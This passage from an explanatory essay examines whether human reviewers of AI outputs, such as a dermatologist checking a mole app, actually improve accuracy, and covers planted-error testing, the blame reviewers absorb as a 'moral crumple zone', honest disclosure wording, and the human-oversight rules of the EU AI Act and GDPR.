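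Expertise helps a reviewer notice wrong answers, but it may also make her reject more right ones than a beginner would. Irlenbusch cites research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice.

A reviewer can have the authority to overrule the system and still be discouraged from doing so. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if she has to file a report whenever she overrules it, she may let some errors pass because she expects trouble justifying the change. A company could also ask for a short reason for some approvals, so that agreeing isn't always easier. This remedy is an inference from their argument, and it could just add paperwork.

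She may also have a second duty that conflicts with the first. In another of their examples, a human resources manager has to make sure hiring software is fair and also invite only the best candidates. He can't do both if the only way to make the process fairer is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

A company can measure its catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to human oversight. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose.

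AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because they could do real damage in live use. But reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. One way to avoid this is to add old photos whose diagnoses are already confirmed to the doctor's normal queue, so that no patient is waiting for the result. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the app's real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

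Finding 30 of 100 planted errors suggests a catch rate somewhere between 21% and 39%. The company also needs the false overturn rate, which takes many more cases to measure because it is so low. If the doctor wrongly changes 20 of 1,000 correct results, the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. Even if her catch rate were known to be exactly 30%, her review would start to help at an error rate somewhere between

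0.011 / (0.30 + 0.011) = 3.5% and 0.029 / (0.30 + 0.029) = 8.8%

A company whose app is wrong 5% of the time would still not know whether its human reviewer was helping. Small tests can show that a reviewer catches no errors, but they can't support a precise claim in an advertisement.

AESIA also wants a record of the system's proposed action and the person's final one. A company can use this record to count how often the doctor changes a result, but it needs later diagnoses to find out whether the changes were right.

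### Who answers for mistakes

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term compares this person, who shields the technology from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning by Ranisch and colleagues that both doctors and patients can become scapegoats in this way when an AI fails for reasons nobody can see.

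The four conditions help explain when such blame is unfair. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A company that shows the doctor only the app's verdicts denies her epistemic access, so it can't fairly blame her for missing a melanoma that was visible in the photo. Responsibility can also be shared, and whoever set her workload should bear some of it.

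Companies may also be tempted to blame the software. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people received milder punishment for a bad outcome when they had delegated the task to a machine that failed than when they had done it themselves. Delegating to another person brought no comparable reduction in punishment. So a company should decide in advance who will answer to patients if something goes wrong, and tell both the doctor and the patients.

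### Rewriting "reviewed by humans"

The description of human review is part of the design because it affects what users do with a result. "Reviewed by humans" could describe every arrangement in the table of doctors except the first. A more useful description would give the details below, which use figures from the row where one doctor reads the uncertain photos.

| What users need to know | What the company could write |
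|---|---|
| Who checks | "A dermatologist checks some of our results." |
| What share, and which | "She looks at the 1 photo in 10 that the app finds hardest to judge." |
| With what power | "She sees the photo before you get your result, and she can change the result." |
| With what measured effect | "In our latest test, 200 of 10,000 results were wrong before her check and 182 were wrong after it." |
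| Who answers for mistakes | "We are responsible for every result. You can ask us to look at yours again." |

The company should also publish separate figures for missed melanomas and false alarms. Laux would also have it disclose any other AI the doctor uses to help her check. He wants the results of reviewers' tests made public in a form that ordinary people can understand, especially when a government uses the system.

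An honest statement may be less useful for marketing, since the doctor prevents only 18 errors in 10,000 results. But readers also learn that the app alone is right 98% of the time, which may reassure them more than the doctor's involvement does.

Experiments in the literature covered here have tested parts of a statement like this one, but none has tested a complete one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people rate a procedure differently when they learn how much work the human does. Irlenbusch distinguishes between disclosing the source of an output and giving information about performance. Knowing the source doesn't tell users whether they should rely on the output. In forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues, people became less averse to an algorithm as they learned how well it did relative to them.

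Other evidence suggests that many readers will ignore the numbers. Irlenbusch cites work by Diecidue and colleagues in which people underreacted to changes in the probability that a machine's predictions were accurate. Bigman and Gray found that a higher success rate had no significant effect when people rated only one decision-maker. Printing the pre-review and post-review error rates side by side might therefore help, although nobody has tested this.

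Companies also have a reason to stay vague about human review. Irlenbusch reports that Greiner and colleagues found that people on fixed pay used an algorithm more when it was described as "human-augmented". If that description is enough to increase use, a company gains little commercially by measuring how well its reviewers perform and publishing a modest result.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which takes more than having a person present. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't prevent it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that its reviewers have the necessary competence, training,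 authority and support.

These rules make it possible for review to work, but they don't require evidence that it does. In 2023, Laux concluded that a draft of the law didn't oblige anyone to test whether reviewers were effective. The final text of Article 14 doesn't mention such a test either. Sterz and colleagues think courts will have to decide what "effective" means, and they note that the law contains little about reviewers' intentions.

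For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because either person can block a match, the rule reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones, which is sensible if a false match could get an innocent person arrested. EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule. Laux objects that if the purpose is better judgement, two people are almost always too few and the law should require a third.

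None of these high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

- From December 2, 2027, they apply to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, which would include the bank's loan software. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists systems for decisions about dismissals in this group.
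- From August 2, 2028, they apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The mole app would probably belong here.

The later dates give standards bodies time to work out how companies can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but the dates won't move if the standards are late. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a mole app in early 2028 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

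Some of the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. For example, companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI and must disclose deepfakes. These duties concern the AI's involvement, so they don't require a company to tell users how well its human reviewers perform. Companies must also help their staff understand AI, but Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* notes that the amended law requires no specific outcome.

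Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as consent. If "solely" is read literally, a company could escape the rule by having someone sign each decision. In Laux's example, an AI recommends which students to admit, and Article 22 does not apply if an employee makes the final decision.

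European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2017 guidelines, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Of the three loan reviewers described earlier, only the experienced officer who can change decisions would qualify. But the guidelines don't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. If she never changes a decision, it may be because the software is excellent or because she isn't reading the files.

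California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same problem. If a manager signs every dismissal the software proposes, those decisions weren't made by AI alone. Unless such a law also defines what the manager must do, it requires a manager to be involved but doesn't require the review to be effective.

### When accuracy isn't the point

Some people want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as dignity, so Irlenbusch warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational. He cites experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which people relied more on an AI after learning how well it performed, but rarely stopped wanting personal control. In research by Bauer and Gill, people whose algorithmic score had been disclosed saw a human's decision to override it as an act of kindness. A loan applicant might value that kindness even if the bank's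 decisions became no more accurate on average.

This is a good argument for a human who can listen to people and act on what they tell her, but not for a reviewer who approves everything unread. That reviewer exercises no control and hasn't considered anyone's case. If people accept a decision because they believe she considered theirs, the company has misled them into accepting it.

Also, not everyone sees a process as more legitimate when a human is visibly involved. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Avery and colleagues in which job applicants at a technology firm learned that an AI would evaluate them. The share of women who completed their applications rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men, closing the gap in completion rates. Some of those women may have expected a human evaluator to be biased.

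Adding a human for legitimacy can also reduce accuracy, as it does when the doctor reads every photo from the best app, and patients might not accept the extra errors if they knew about them. The company could instead have her explain results, hear complaints and re-examine a photo when a patient asks. Patients would have someone to talk to, and she would have far fewer chances to replace a correct result with a wrong one. The company could then tell patients "You can speak to a doctor about your result", which describes what she does without suggesting that she has checked the result.
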